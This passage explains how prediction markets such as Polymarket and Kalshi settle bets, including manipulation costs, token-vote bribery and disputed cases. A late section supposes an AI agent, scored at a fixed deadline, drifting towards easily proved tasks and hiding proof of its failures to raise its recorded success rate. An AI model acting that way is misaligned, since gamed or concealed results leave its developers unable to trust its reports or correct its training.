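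The other repair is to settle on an average price. Polymarket began doing this in August 2026, a few weeks after press coverage of the study, and from 14 August it averaged over the last 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds then moves the settlement price by only a sixth as much. The bursts largely disappeared, and late pushes against the favourite succeeded no more often than in normal periods. Accounts that had made $7.4 million in manipulated periods during the 79 days before the change made $8,000 in the 79 days after it. The researchers had selected these accounts for their earlier profits, so some of that fall would have happened anyway. The change in trading is better evidence that averaging worked.

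### The cost of interference

| Case | What interference required | What it could earn |
|---|---|---|
| Paris thermometer | Possibly a few minutes beside the sensor with a source of heat | $21,398 for one trader on 15 April |
| Myrnohrad map | One edit by someone with access | Up to 330 times the stake |
| Fabian's report | Messages, a forged email and an offer to share the winnings | About $400,000 each for two bettors |
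| Bitcoin price | A large order in the last few seconds | About $5,100 per manipulated period for all the suspected accounts together |

The Bitcoin order can cost little, because the trader still owns the Bitcoin afterwards and can sell it. In the manipulated periods, the typical gap between purchases and sales was about $18,000 per ten seconds. The researchers' threshold for a push was 16 times that, or roughly $290,000. If the price falls back by 0.05% before the trader sells, a push of that size costs about $145 plus trading fees.

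Tampering costs so little here that whether it is worthwhile depends mostly on the chance of detection and the size of the penalty. Outsiders spotted the Paris spikes quickly, and the institute's false edit was gone by morning. But detection deters bettors only if someone can identify the culprit or recover the money. The French regulator criticised Polymarket for not verifying the identities of its French and European users, and the trader who won $21,398 deleted the account.

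The publishers had little reason to prepare for this. The airport station exists to help pilots and air traffic controllers, and Hallali told DL News that weather stations are not designed "to resist deliberate interference". A publisher protects its records according to how much errors would harm it and its usual readers. A betting market increases the reward for falsifying a record without giving the publisher any money to defend it. The platform collects the fees but doesn't bear the harm, which includes threats to the reporter and, as Hallali warned, the danger that false airport readings pose to aircraft.

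A source's usual readers can also tolerate errors that a market cannot. A military analyst who sees a false advance on the map one evening can read the corrected version the next morning, but a bettor who wins because of the error keeps the money unless the rules let the market wait for corrections or reverse the payment.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather* (2026) recounts how American weather officials faced the same trouble in the 1920s, when illegal lotteries paid out on the official temperatures printed in newspapers. Gamblers offered officials bribes of up to $1,000 to falsify the figures. In St. Louis, gamblers altered reports while messenger boys were carrying them to newspapers. The Weather Bureau asked newspapers to reject any report with erasures, which guarded against tampering in transit but not against a bribed official. In New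 Orleans there was talk of newspapers suspending weather data for a month to stop the betting. The bureau's chief said in 1929 that it could not withhold such important information from the public just because some people gambled on it.

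## How do token votes decide what happened, and how have they failed?

A platform can avoid relying on a single publisher by having people vote on what happened. When traders dispute a result on Polymarket, holders of UMA, a token that anyone can buy, vote on it. Each vote counts in proportion to the number of tokens the voter has committed. Someone who wants a false result has to mislead the voters, pay them or outvote them.

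### From a proposal to a vote

UMA's system accepts an answer unless somebody objects, which is why its developers call it an "optimistic" oracle. Polymarket's documentation from late November 2026 gives these steps and typical times.

| Step | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A proposer names the winning outcome and posts a bond, typically $750 | Once the outcome is known |
| Challenge window | Anyone can dispute the answer by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the market pays out | 2 hours |
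| First dispute | The market resets, and a new proposal starts a new challenge window | At least 2 hours |
| Second dispute | The question goes to the token holders, and anyone can submit evidence on the chat service Discord | 24 to 48 hours |
| Vote | The token holders decide | About 48 hours |

A disputed market usually takes four to six days to resolve. It can take longer because a vote may roll over into a later round, according to Polymarket's changelog.

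The reset after the first dispute keeps an obviously mistaken objection from delaying payment. *UMA CTF Adapter*, Polymarket's technical guide to the software that connects it to UMA, explains that a second dispute suggests a real disagreement. In December 2026, for instance, a contract on whether Bitcoin would move in wallets attributed to its inventor went to final review after traders challenged two "yes" proposals, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026).

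The bonds are meant to discourage careless claims. A proposer who wins a dispute gets the bond back plus half of the disputer's bond, according to Polymarket's help pages. If a winning disputer earns the same, someone with no bet on the question gains $375 by winning and loses $750 by losing, so a dispute is worthwhile only if they are more than two-thirds sure. Someone who would also collect $10,000 from a reversal risks $1,500 to gain $10,750, even if they have to pay for both disputes, so disputing is worthwhile if their chance of success is above about 12%. Large bets can therefore attract disputes even when the proposed answer is probably right.

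Polymarket can influence the vote by publishing "additional context" after trading has begun. These clarifications are not allowed to change the basic intent of the question, and voters are supposed to take them into account.

Votes in UMA are secret at first, under a method called commit-reveal, which UMA presents as a protection against collusion. Each voter publishes a scrambled version of their vote that nobody else can read, then reveals the vote after everyone has committed. This prevents voters from waiting to see which side is ahead and joining it. Voters on the losing side then forfeit staked tokens to the winning side.

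### Who can propose an answer

Since September 2025, Polymarket has been able to restrict proposals for how a market should resolve to a list of approved blockchain accounts, called addresses. According to Polymarket Guide's *Whitelist*, most proposals now have this restriction, though Polymarket's documentation still says anyone can propose a resolution. Under the current criteria in UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist*, an address needs at least five proposals in the past six months and an accuracy above 95%. Newcomers can qualify by making proposals in the remaining unrestricted markets.

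The argument for the list is that the proposers it excludes made few proposals but most of the errors. Polymarket Guide's *The Proposer Whitelist* reports that the first 40 listed addresses had made 96% of the proposals in the preceding three months and were right 99.7% of the time, while everyone else was right 85.8% of the time. Out of 1,000 proposals, the listed addresses would get about 3 of their 960 wrong and the others about 6 of their 40, so excluding the others should remove about two thirds of the errors. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59% in the first month, roughly as expected, and disputes fell by 68%, although it compares that month with only one earlier month.

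The list mainly prevents mistimed and careless proposals. More than 80% of disputes had ended with a ruling that the proposal came too early, according to Polymarket Guide's *Whitelist Address Standards*. Experience can help a proposer avoid that error, but it does not settle questions on which informed people disagree.

The list also gives two companies more control. Risk Labs, the organisation behind UMA, manages the list and can change its criteria at its discretion, while Polymarket decides which markets use it. The first list included addresses belonging to both companies' staff, and outsiders cannot tell who owns the rest. Anyone can still dispute a listed proposer's answer, which limits the harm a bad proposer can do if somebody is watching during the two hours.

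### The contracts of 2026

By late November 2026, Polymarket had also introduced a second version of the programs that hold traders' money and pay the winners. According to Polymarket's contracts page, a component called OracleAggregator receives results from approved reporting programs and passes on the final result for payment. OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm, audited UMA's reporting program in July.

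In the audited design, a first dispute automatically opens a replacement request. The token holders still rule on the original proposal, but the market settles on the result of the replacement request instead. Suppose someone proposes "yes", a trader disputes it, and a new proposer also answers "yes". If nobody disputes the second answer in time, the market can pay "yes" even if the token holders later rule that the first "yes" was wrong. OpenZeppelin describes this as intended and notes that the older system worked the same way.

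A result becomes final only when an authorised account, called the resolver, settles the request. If the resolver never acts, or the voters keep ruling that it is too early, the market can stay open indefinitely. Polymarket's administrator or arbitrator can also enter a result by another route, so a disputed question can be settled without a vote. ChainSecurity's *Polymarket NegRiskAdapter Audit* describes a similar power in the older system, an emergency procedure for groups of linked markets. OpenZeppelin's audit assumes that everyone with special powers is honest and competent, so it tests the program against outsiders but not against the companies that run it.

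### Why voters earn money for agreeing with each other

UMA has no separate record of the truth to check votes against, so it rewards voters for agreeing with the majority. If it had such a record, it could use it to decide which bettors to pay and would not need a vote.

Each voter therefore has to predict what the others will say. The true answer is a natural guess, because people can reach it separately by looking at the same events. Game theorists use the term "Schelling point" for an answer that people converge on without consulting each other. If everyone expects the others to vote truthfully, each voter does best by voting truthfully too.

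The same payment rule supports a false answer just as well as a true one. It rewards voters for matching the other voters, who are expected to choose the true answer. If everyone instead expects a false answer to win, an honest voter loses tokens.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* gives two reasons to expect truthful voting anyway. If an attacker buys tokens and votes for a false answer, honest holders can take the attacker's stake by voting against it, so they have an incentive to do so as long as each expects the others to do the same. Holders also have a reason to protect the value of their tokens, which would fall if false results led platforms to stop using UMA's oracle.

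### A bribe that can cost nothing

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a bribe that works even when voters expect others to vote honestly. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, credits the idea to the computer scientist Andrew Miller. The target is a vote that pays P to everyone in the majority and nothing to the rest. The briber promises to pay P + ε, where ε is any small amount, to everyone who votes for the false answer, but only if that answer loses.

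Suppose the true answer is "no", the reward P is $10 and ε is $1. A voter then faces these payments.

| | Most others vote "no" | Most others vote "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Vote "no" | $10 | $0 |
| Vote "yes" without the bribe | $0 | $10 |
| Vote "yes" with the bribe | $11 | $10 |

With the bribe on offer, voting "yes" pays more whatever the other voters do. Even a voter who is certain that the attack will fail should vote "yes", because the briber pays $11 if it does. If all the voters reason this way, "yes" wins. The briber promised to pay only if "yes" lost and so owes nothing, and the oracle pays the voters their $10.

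The briber still needs enough money to make the promise believable. With 1,001 voters, at most 500 can vote "yes" and lose, so the briber could owe up to 500 × $11 = $5,500. A program on the blockchain could hold that sum and pay it automatically, so voters would not have to trust the briber.

Penalties raise this sum, but a successful attack still costs nothing. If voters on the losing side also forfeit $1,000 each, the bribe has to cover that loss and becomes $1,011, so the briber needs up to $505,500 in reserve. Buterin discusses a version of this defence by the economist Paul Sztorc in which closer votes carry larger penalties, up to a voter's whole deposit in a near tie. This is meant to make the reserve so large that perhaps nobody can raise it.

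Buterin also considers having a later round of voting decide who earns the reward for the current one, so that a briber would have to corrupt every later round too. But if voters expect the briber to win some distant round by paying for it, they have a reason to vote with the briber in the round before, and so on back to the present. Corrupting thousands of rounds may then cost little more than corrupting one.

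Another defence is for the voters to cheat the briber by splitting their votes. If 51% vote "no", the true answer, and 49% vote "yes", then "no" wins and the briber has to pay almost half of the voters. This is the most profitable strategy for the voters as a group, but each of them would earn more by voting "yes", so they abandon it and "yes" wins.

UMA's secret ballot does not stop this bribe either, because votes become public at the reveal stage and the briber can check them before paying. Ordinary elections make bribery harder by preventing voters from proving how they voted, but UMA needs a record of each vote to determine who gains and loses tokens.

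The argument assumes that voters care only about the payments in the table. A holder with many tokens may turn down a small bribe because accepting it could lower the tokens' value, and others may simply be honest. Buterin points out that Bitcoin has a similar weakness and has survived, possibly because enough participants are altruistic. In his follow-up, *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015), he observes that many such systems resist attackers up to a certain size, but a large enough attacker can succeed at no cost.

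### The price of a false result

An attacker can also buy tokens and vote directly. A token vote is secure against this only if

loss on the tokens bought + any penalties > gain from the false result.

The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that in July 2025 the ten largest UMA voters held about 6.5 million tokens, or 30% of the average number used in a vote. A typical vote therefore involved roughly 22 million tokens. If a bare majority decides, a newcomer needs slightly more than 22 million to outvote everyone else. If the attacker buys them at $1 each and resells them at 60 cents after the scandal, the attack costs about $9 million, although the purchases would probably push up the price and raise that cost. An attacker who stood to gain $20 million from a false result would still profit.

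Bets weaken this condition because they lie outside the voting system. UMA can set the penalty for a wrong vote, but it cannot limit what a voter has bet on the outcome. A voter who stands to lose $1,000 of tokens but has bet $100,000 on "yes" does not need a bribe to vote falsely, because a false "yes" pays them with the losing traders' money. Traders can also bet on the same event on another platform, where the voting system has no record of their positions. The sums are also growing. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a dispute over whether an interim agreement with Iran counted as a "permanent" peace deal held up a $345 million market.

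Existing holders also have the advantage of already owning some of the tokens they need. If the ten largest voters acted together against everyone else, they would need about 9 million extra tokens instead of 22 million.

Token holders also bear only part of the harm from a false result. The Defiant puts the total value of UMA tokens at about $95 million at the time. If a false result cut that by 20%, holders would lose $19 million in total, but someone with 5% of the tokens would lose only $950,000 and would still profit if the false result brought them $2 million from bets. Someone who owned half the tokens would lose $9.5 million and so be more careful, but could also come close to deciding votes alone. Spreading the tokens widely therefore makes the oracle harder to control but weakens each holder's reason to protect it. The layered protocol that Liu, Yang and colleagues propose is meant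 to keep manipulation unprofitable despite such problems.

### The Ukraine mineral deal

In March 2025, Polymarket had a market of about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a deal giving the United States access to its minerals. The two governments had seemed to reach an agreement in February. According to Astral Codex Ten, the UMA process ruled then that this was not a full agreement, and the apparent deal soon fell apart.

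In March, traders who had bet on "yes" argued that the February agreement should have counted. Their case was arguable, since both sides had appeared to accept a deal. But the case for "no" was much stronger, because there was no mutual agreement, the process had already rejected the same argument, and Polymarket issued a clarification that it was too early to resolve the market. The voters still chose "yes".

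Published accounts explain this differently. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* blames a large UMA holder who cast many "yes" votes. Astral Codex Ten describes a group of "yes" bettors who waited until Polymarket's staff were away and few people were voting, then flooded the discussion with their argument. A Polymarket employee recommended "no" two minutes before the deadline. Voters almost always follow such recommendations, but this one came too late for them to change their votes. Polymarket's representatives, apparently unwilling to be on the losing side, then switched their recommendation to "yes".

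These explanations can both be true, because a large holder has more influence when turnout is low. Neither account shows how much the holder had bet on the outcome, which would be important evidence of a motive.

The final vote was 99% for "yes", probably because of the payment rule rather than because the facts were clear. Once voters expected "yes" to win, they expected to lose tokens by voting "no". The secret ballot could not prevent this, because voters had already seen the campaign in the public discussion.

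Polymarket conceded that the market had resolved "against the expectations of our users and our clarification". It still refused to refund people who had correctly bet on "no", saying that this "wasn't a market failure", by which it presumably meant that the procedure had followed its rules. It said it would build systems to prevent a repeat.

The case also weakens the claim that token holders decide independently. If voters nearly always follow Polymarket's recommendation, the company usually supplies the answer and the vote confirms it. This is a safeguard when the recommendation is right and arrives in time, but when it is late, voters may converge on whichever argument is most prominent.

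### Zelensky's suit

The most famous dispute was over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. He had dressed mostly in military-style clothes since the Russian invasion and had vowed not to wear a suit until the war ended. Then he appeared in a series of dark, more formal outfits that were somewhere between military clothes and a suit.

A proposer answered "yes" on 1 July. After nine days and several disputes from traders, the market resolved "no". About $242 million changed hands, 57% of it in the last six days, after the market should have settled. The period in question was over by then, so roughly $138 million of trading was in effect a bet on how the voters would decide rather than on what Zelensky would wear.

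People who had bet on "yes" pointed out that the result was supposed to follow a consensus of credible reporting and that many news organisations had called the outfit a suit. Those who had bet on "no" had a precedent from May, when UMA's voters ruled that a similar outfit in an otherwise identical market was not a suit. At that time, most of the press had avoided the word. A menswear expert told Wired that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit but that most people would not think of it as one.

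Critics accused large UMA holders of choosing "no" to protect their own bets. The Defiant found no proof of this, and Hart Lambur, a co-founder of UMA, called the accusations "meritless". Astral Codex Ten also describes the case as an honest disagreement over unclear rules, and the mineral deal as the only well-known dispute in which the oracle truly failed. Wording and timing caused problems again in a market about the company Strategy's Bitcoin.

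The limited evidence supports Lambur, but evidence that voters were protecting their bets would be hard to find, because when either answer is defensible, such a voter can cast the same vote as an honest one and give the same reasons. In the mineral-deal market, outsiders could at least compare the result with the fact that no deal existed.

The Defiant contrasts the $242 million of trading with the $95 million value of all UMA tokens, but this comparison overstates how profitable buying the vote would have been. Trading volume counts a contract every time it changes hands, so a $1 contract that ten people buy in turn can add several dollars to the total. The amount an attacker could win depends on the contracts they hold at the end, and on finding enough traders to sell to them cheaply.

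### What the voters have at stake

Votes and bets both leave public records on a blockchain, so analysts can compare them. The Wall Street Journal did this in 2026, and *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises the findings. At least 60% of active UMA voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had money on the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power.

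The first figure is based on who has a Polymarket account, which shows only that a voter can bet there, while the second requires a bet on the disputed question itself. Analysts can miss bets that a voter places through another, unlinked wallet, so the true share of disputes with a conflicted voter may well be higher than one in five. But a dispute is included in that share even if its only conflicted voter held a few tokens and bet $10. Neither figure shows how often conflicted voters changed the result. Analysts would have to remove those votes and recount, and even this would miss the effect on other voters who followed them.

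The concentration figures also differ because The Defiant's 30% compares the holdings of the ten top voters with average turnout, while the Journal counted the ten largest wallets in individual disputes. The 6.5 million tokens that make up 30% of an average vote would make up half of a vote in which only 13 million tokens were cast. Holdings may also have changed in the ten months or so between the two analyses. Both analyses count wallets, although one person can own several.

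Some voters openly defend betting on the markets they vote on. UMA.rocks, a group involved in UMA voting, removed a prominent member known as Scout over allegations of market manipulation. Scout admitted to regularly voting on markets they had bet on, and told the Journal that the only alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". This argument has some merit, because someone who has bet on a question has probably read its rules closely, while an outsider has little reason to spend hours deciding whether an outfit is a suit for a small voting reward.

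But informed bettors could submit evidence and leave the decision to others, as witnesses do in court. Enforcement is a harder problem. If UMA barred voters from ruling on their own bets, they could bet through another wallet or have a friend bet for them, and anonymous accounts would make this hard to detect.

Polymarket also had a legal motive for choosing UMA. Chepkova says that outsourcing disputes in 2022 strengthened Polymarket's argument that it was a decentralised offshore system outside the jurisdiction of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American derivatives regulator. Nic Carter, a partner at the investment firm Castle Island Ventures, told the Journal that Polymarket should be responsible for resolving disputes, not "mysterious, anonymous token holders".

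A Polymarket spokeswoman responded to the criticism by saying that the system "distributes resolution authority across a transparent, marketwide framework" and that only 0.2% of contracts trigger UMA votes, according to Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*. Shayne Coplan, the company's founder, called the process "messy" at Harvard Business School in March 2026 and said that fixes were coming.

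### How rare are disputes?

Independent data support the claim that disputes are rare. In *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected Polymarket's blockchain records up to 1 September 2026 and found 4,334 disputes among 2,123,464 proposals, or 0.2%. This matches Polymarket's figure partly by coincidence, because Jia and colleagues count every dispute, including a first dispute that only resets the market, while Polymarket's figure covers contracts that reach a vote.

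Disputes have nevertheless increased in number as the platform has grown. Chepkova reports that more than 1,150 markets had gone to arbitration in 2026 by mid-May, more than in all of 2025.

A dispute rate of 0.2% is also a poor measure of how much money depends on votes. Most markets are about routine questions with obvious answers, such as who won a match, and disputes tend to arise where the stakes are large and the answer is unclear. Suppose that of 1,000 markets, 998 are undisputed with $100,000 at stake in each, and two are disputed with $100 million at stake in each. The disputed markets are 0.2% of the total but account for two thirds of the money.

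An undisputed result can also be wrong. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process* introduces the story of a baseball market that resolved wrongly, and notes that the system works if someone is available to dispute an incorrect proposal. A trader who is asleep during the two-hour dispute window cannot object. In small markets, an observer with no bet may also have little reason to check, since a successful dispute earns only a few hundred dollars and most proposals are correct.

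Polymarket may eventually stop using UMA. The Paypers' *Polymarket overhauls exchange infrastructure, launches USDC-backed Polymarket USD token* reports that the company is expected to issue its own token, which could take over the voting. If that token were worth more than UMA's, votes would cost more to buy. But Polymarket's traders would be among its most likely holders, so conflicts of interest could become more common unless the rules barred traders from voting on markets they had bet on.

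## What happens when the proof comes late or the rule is unclear?

A market can pay the wrong side even when every record is genuine and every voter is honest, because the proof may arrive after the deadline or the rule may be unclear about which evidence counts. Polymarket has had expensive disputes of both kinds, in which traders argued mainly about dates and the meaning of words.

### A sale nobody knew about

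The company Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, holds more than 840,000 bitcoin. Polymarket offered contracts on whether it would sell any by various dates, including 31 May 2026. The Block's *Michael Saylor's Strategy sells 32 bitcoin for $2.5 million* (2026) reports that Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May, its first sale since December 2022. Strategy disclosed the sale in a filing with the American securities regulator on the morning of 1 June, about eight hours after the 31 May contract's deadline.

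Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, reproduces the rule. "Yes" would win if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin by 11:59 PM ET" on the date in the market's title. The rule set no deadline for proof of the sale. The primary source would be "information from MSTR and on-chain data", meaning the company and the public record of bitcoin transfers, but a consensus of credible reporting would also count.

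When the news came out, the price of "yes" jumped from about 10 cents to about 80, according to the investment firm Galaxy. One trader bought roughly 700,000 contracts at around 76 cents each, thinking the profit was certain. Then, at 1 p.m. in New York, Polymarket posted a clarification, stating that nothing had confirmed a sale within the market's timeframe and that "confirmation achieved outside of the market's timeframe does not qualify".

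The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) reports that traders disputed two "no" proposals, which sent the question to UMA's token holders. By then the price of "yes" had fallen to 12 cents. The token holders chose "no" on 3 June.

The argument for "yes" is that the question was about a sale, not an announcement. Strategy, which was one of the primary sources, sold before the deadline. Polymarket added the requirement for timely confirmation only after the deadline had passed and the sale was public, so nobody could have considered it when they first bet.

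The argument for "no" is that a market has to close eventually. If later proof always counted, "no" could never safely win, because a company might reveal in August that it had sold in May. At midnight on 31 May, no public evidence supported "yes". The voters also had to consider Polymarket's clarification.

This justifies a deadline for proof, but not one at the same minute as the deadline for the sale. American companies generally have four business days to report a significant event on the form that Strategy used, and 31 May was a Sunday. Strategy could therefore sell on the last day, report the sale on time and still be too late for the market. Allowing one more week for proof would have avoided the problem and delayed payment by only a few days, since the dispute itself lasted until 3 June.

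The contracts for 30 June and 31 December resolved "yes" without a dispute. Someone who looked only at Polymarket's results would conclude that Strategy sold in June, and a developer who trained a forecasting model on those results would reward it for predicting the wrong date. People who bet on a sale by 31 May were right but got nothing.

Two of them, William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued Polymarket, its chief executive Shayne Coplan and others in a New York state court on 3 July. The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) quotes their complaint that a market which refuses to honor a proven event "does not seek truth; it controls payout". They allege breach of contract and deceptive practices, and want the $1 that each "yes" contract would have paid. They also seek triple damages and an injunction, according to The Defiant's *Traders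 Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026), which reported that Polymarket had not yet responded publicly. The outcome will probably depend largely on whether the court thinks the clarification explained the rule or changed it.

### An official result against the tally sheets

In Venezuela's presidential election of July 2024, the proof came quickly but the sources disagreed. Under Polymarket's rule, "official information" from Venezuela was the primary source, but a consensus of "credible reporting" would also count. The country's electoral council declared that Nicolás Maduro had won with about 51% of the vote, but it did not publish results for individual polling stations. The opposition collected printed tallies from more than 80% of the voting machines, which showed its candidate, Edmundo González, with about twice as many votes as Maduro. The Carter Center, an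 American organization that had observed the election, said the vote could not be considered democratic.

After a dispute, UMA's voters chose González. The tallies are strong evidence that he received more votes, so the payment probably matched the truth. But it contradicted the source ranked first in the rule, and people who had bet on Maduro could reasonably say they had relied on the rule's wording. Maduro also stayed in office, so a trader who took "winning" to mean becoming president would have lost the bet despite forecasting correctly.

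The word "primary" caused the trouble because it ranks the sources without specifying when a lower-ranked one can override a higher-ranked one. If official information always prevails, a government can decide bets on its own election by announcing a result. If the press can override official information, the judge has to decide which outlets are credible and how many of them must agree. The Strategy rule also listed a primary source followed by credible reporting, but in that case the sources agreed about the sale once they had reported it.

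### The meaning of "permanent"

By 15 June 2026, traders had exchanged more than $345 million of Polymarket contracts on whether the United States and Iran would reach a peace deal by each of several deadlines, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026). By 17 June, the contract with the 15 June deadline had attracted more than $120 million, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026).

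The contracts required a "permanent peace deal". The agreement had to indicate that hostilities "have ended or will permanently cease", or use equivalent language, and explicitly temporary agreements did not count. The forecasting site Manifold copied this rule for its market *US x Iran permanent peace deal by June 30*. A market using the rule could settle based on the agreement's wording, without waiting to see whether the peace lasted.

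On 14 June, President Trump announced that a deal was complete, and Iran's Supreme National Security Council later confirmed that the two countries had finalized a memorandum of understanding. Supporters of "yes" also cited Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif. According to 杨 in *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议*, Sharif had described the deal as an immediate and permanent end to military operations.

Supporters of "no" replied that nobody had yet signed a final document and that part of the deal lasted only 60 days. Reports differ on which part. Chepkova's *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem* (2026) mentions a 60-day reopening of the Strait of Hormuz, while The Block mentions a 60-day ceasefire. NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт* (2026) describes a commitment to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days.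 The difference matters because a 60-day ceasefire would be explicitly temporary, whereas two countries can stop fighting permanently and then negotiate over sanctions for 60 days.

The formal signing took place on 17 June, after the deadline. That day Trump told reporters, "If I don't like it, we'll go back to shooting at them." The remark made the peace sound conditional, but it was not part of the agreement's text.

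More than 99% of the voting power supported "yes", and the market closed as "yes". By then, traders had staked nearly $480 million on the question, according to NEWSru.co.il. One losing trader calculated that 565 participants had voted and that the seven largest holders had cast more than half of the votes. An analysis found that at least three wallets had both bet on "yes" and voted for it. Three wallets' votes probably don't explain so large a majority, but a few large holders can affect which outcome everyone else expects to win. The losing traders said that Polymarket had ignored their complaints and that they planned to go to court.

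The Strategy and Iran decisions are consistent if the voters judged by what the public had been told at the deadline, even though late paperwork prevented a "yes" in only one of them. On 31 May nobody had reported a sale, and on 15 June both governments had announced a deal. But neither rule stated this principle, so a trader who read the rules carefully could still have lost.

### When clarifications arrive

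In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) used blockchain records to reconstruct how 185,550 Polymarket questions moved towards a result up to 30 November 2025. The accounts that created the questions posted 1,549 clarifications on 1,350 of them, about one question in 137.

The study looks at when each clarification came relative to the steps of the resolution process. A market sends UMA a request for an answer, usually when the market is set up, and normally sends another after a first dispute. One clarification can apply to more than one request, so the table covers 1,711 clarification-request pairs.

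| When the clarification arrived | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first request | 58 | 3.4% |
| After the request, before anyone proposed an answer | 1,426 | 83.3% |
| After the first proposal, before a dispute or the end of the challenge window | 17 | 1.0% |
| After a reset, before the new proposal | 99 | 5.8% |
| After the new proposal | 60 | 3.5% |
| After UMA's oracle settled the request | 51 | 3.0% |

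Some of the 83% of clarifications that arrived before anyone proposed an answer may have come after the event. The period before a proposal begins when the market is set up and can continue after the event. Its median length ranges from about two days to nine in the newer versions of Polymarket's system. A clarification posted a week before the event and one posted hours after the news would both fall in this row.

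Nechepurenko could not determine when proof of the event became public, or when the rule first allowed an answer, for any of the 185,550 questions. The study therefore can't show how often proof arrived late, or how many clarifications came after traders knew what had happened. Fifty-one clarifications came after settlement, but the study doesn't establish that they changed anyone's payment. It also doesn't show whether clarifications cause disputes, because creators choose which questions to clarify and may well choose the ones traders are already arguing about.

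### Leaks, silence and lobbying

If payment depends on when the proof appears, people who control the proof can profit by choosing when to release it. Suppose an employee of Strategy knew about the sale on 30 May. The employee could buy "yes" at 10 cents and leak convincing proof before the deadline, turning $1,000 into $10,000. Or they could buy "no" at 90 cents and say nothing, turning $1,000 into about $1,111. When traders think an event is unlikely, leaking the proof earns far more than withholding it.

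Silence is much safer, though, because the employee forges nothing and the company expects employees to keep quiet anyway. It still shapes the evidence by affecting what is on record at the deadline. In terms of the earlier model of falsification, withholding proof takes almost no effort and is hard to detect. There is no sign that anyone at Strategy did either.

An unclear rule also makes it profitable to lobby over its meaning. The trader with 700,000 contracts stood to receive $700,000 if "yes" won and nothing if "no" won, so raising the chance of a favorable ruling by ten percentage points was worth $70,000. Trading continues during a dispute, as Chepkova notes, so people can also buy contracts and then campaign for the reading that pays them. Some of this campaigning is useful, since voters need someone to find the evidence and explain the rule. But the traders who campaign hardest are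 likely to be those with the most money at stake, whether or not they have the better case.

The people who write clarifications have an even better opportunity. "Yes" cost about 80 cents after Strategy's filing and 12 cents after the clarification. Anyone who had seen the clarification in advance could have bought "no" at around 20 cents and soon sold it for more than four times as much. A platform that clarifies its rules during trading therefore needs to stop its staff from betting on the clarifications or sharing drafts.

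### An agent with a deadline

An AI agent has a similar incentive if its developer scores every task at a fixed deadline and treats unproved work as failure. Suppose the agent can choose between two jobs. One is to repair a fault that makes a program crash about once a month. The agent succeeds 90% of the time, but if it succeeds, there is only a 30% chance that the proof arrives before the deadline. The other is to add a feature that a test can check within minutes. The agent succeeds only half the time, but a success has a 95% chance of timely proof. If failures never earn anything, the average rewards are

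0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for the repair, and 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 for the feature.

Training will push the agent towards the feature, even if the developer values the two jobs equally and the repair would succeed almost twice as often. The agent also gains more from timelier proof than from better work. Raising the repair's success rate from 90% to 100% adds 0.03 to the average reward, while raising its chance of timely proof from 30% to 40% adds 0.09.

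The developer could wait longer for proof. If a successful repair has a 30% chance of being proved in each period, and a successful feature has a 95% chance, the repair earns an average of 0.459 after two periods and the feature earns 0.499. After three periods, the repair earns more, at 0.591 against 0.5. But each reward then takes three times as long to arrive, which slows training and gives the agent more time to interfere with the evidence.

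The developer can also give larger rewards for successes that are hard to prove in time. A reward of 1/0.3, or about 3.33, for a proved repair and 1/0.95, or about 1.05, for a proved feature brings the averages back to 0.9 and 0.5. The developer has to know the chances of timely proof to set these rewards. The larger reward also makes forgery more attractive, because a fake proof of a repair now earns about 3.33 instead of 1.

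The developer could instead leave undecided attempts out of the training data. This works if failures are proved as quickly as successes, since the agent's record would then show 90% success on repairs and 50% on features. But leaving out undecided attempts also gives the agent a reason to withhold proof of its failures. If it hid half of its provable failures on features, its recorded success rate there would rise from 50% to 67% without any improvement in its work.

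## Is a company or a language model a safer judge?

An exchange can decide results itself instead of leaving them to token holders. Traders then know who is responsible for a ruling, but they depend on a business with interests of its own. A language model places no bets and nobody can bribe it, but people can practise deceiving it in private before they try in a real market.

### How Kalshi settles a contract

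Kalshi writes the rules and the data source into each contract. After the contract expires, the company applies the rules to the data, which takes from one hour to more than twelve, according to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*.

Some terms leave the company little choice. Kalshi's *ENTITYOUTCOME*, a template for sports contracts, ranks the acceptable sources from the sport's governing body down to news broadcasters. Revisions made after the contract expires don't count, so payment is final and follows the original result, even if officials later strip the winner of the title for doping. Other terms leave more to the company's judgment. If a golfer withdraws before teeing off in a tournament, Kalshi settles the contract at the last fair price "in the sole discretion of the Exchange".

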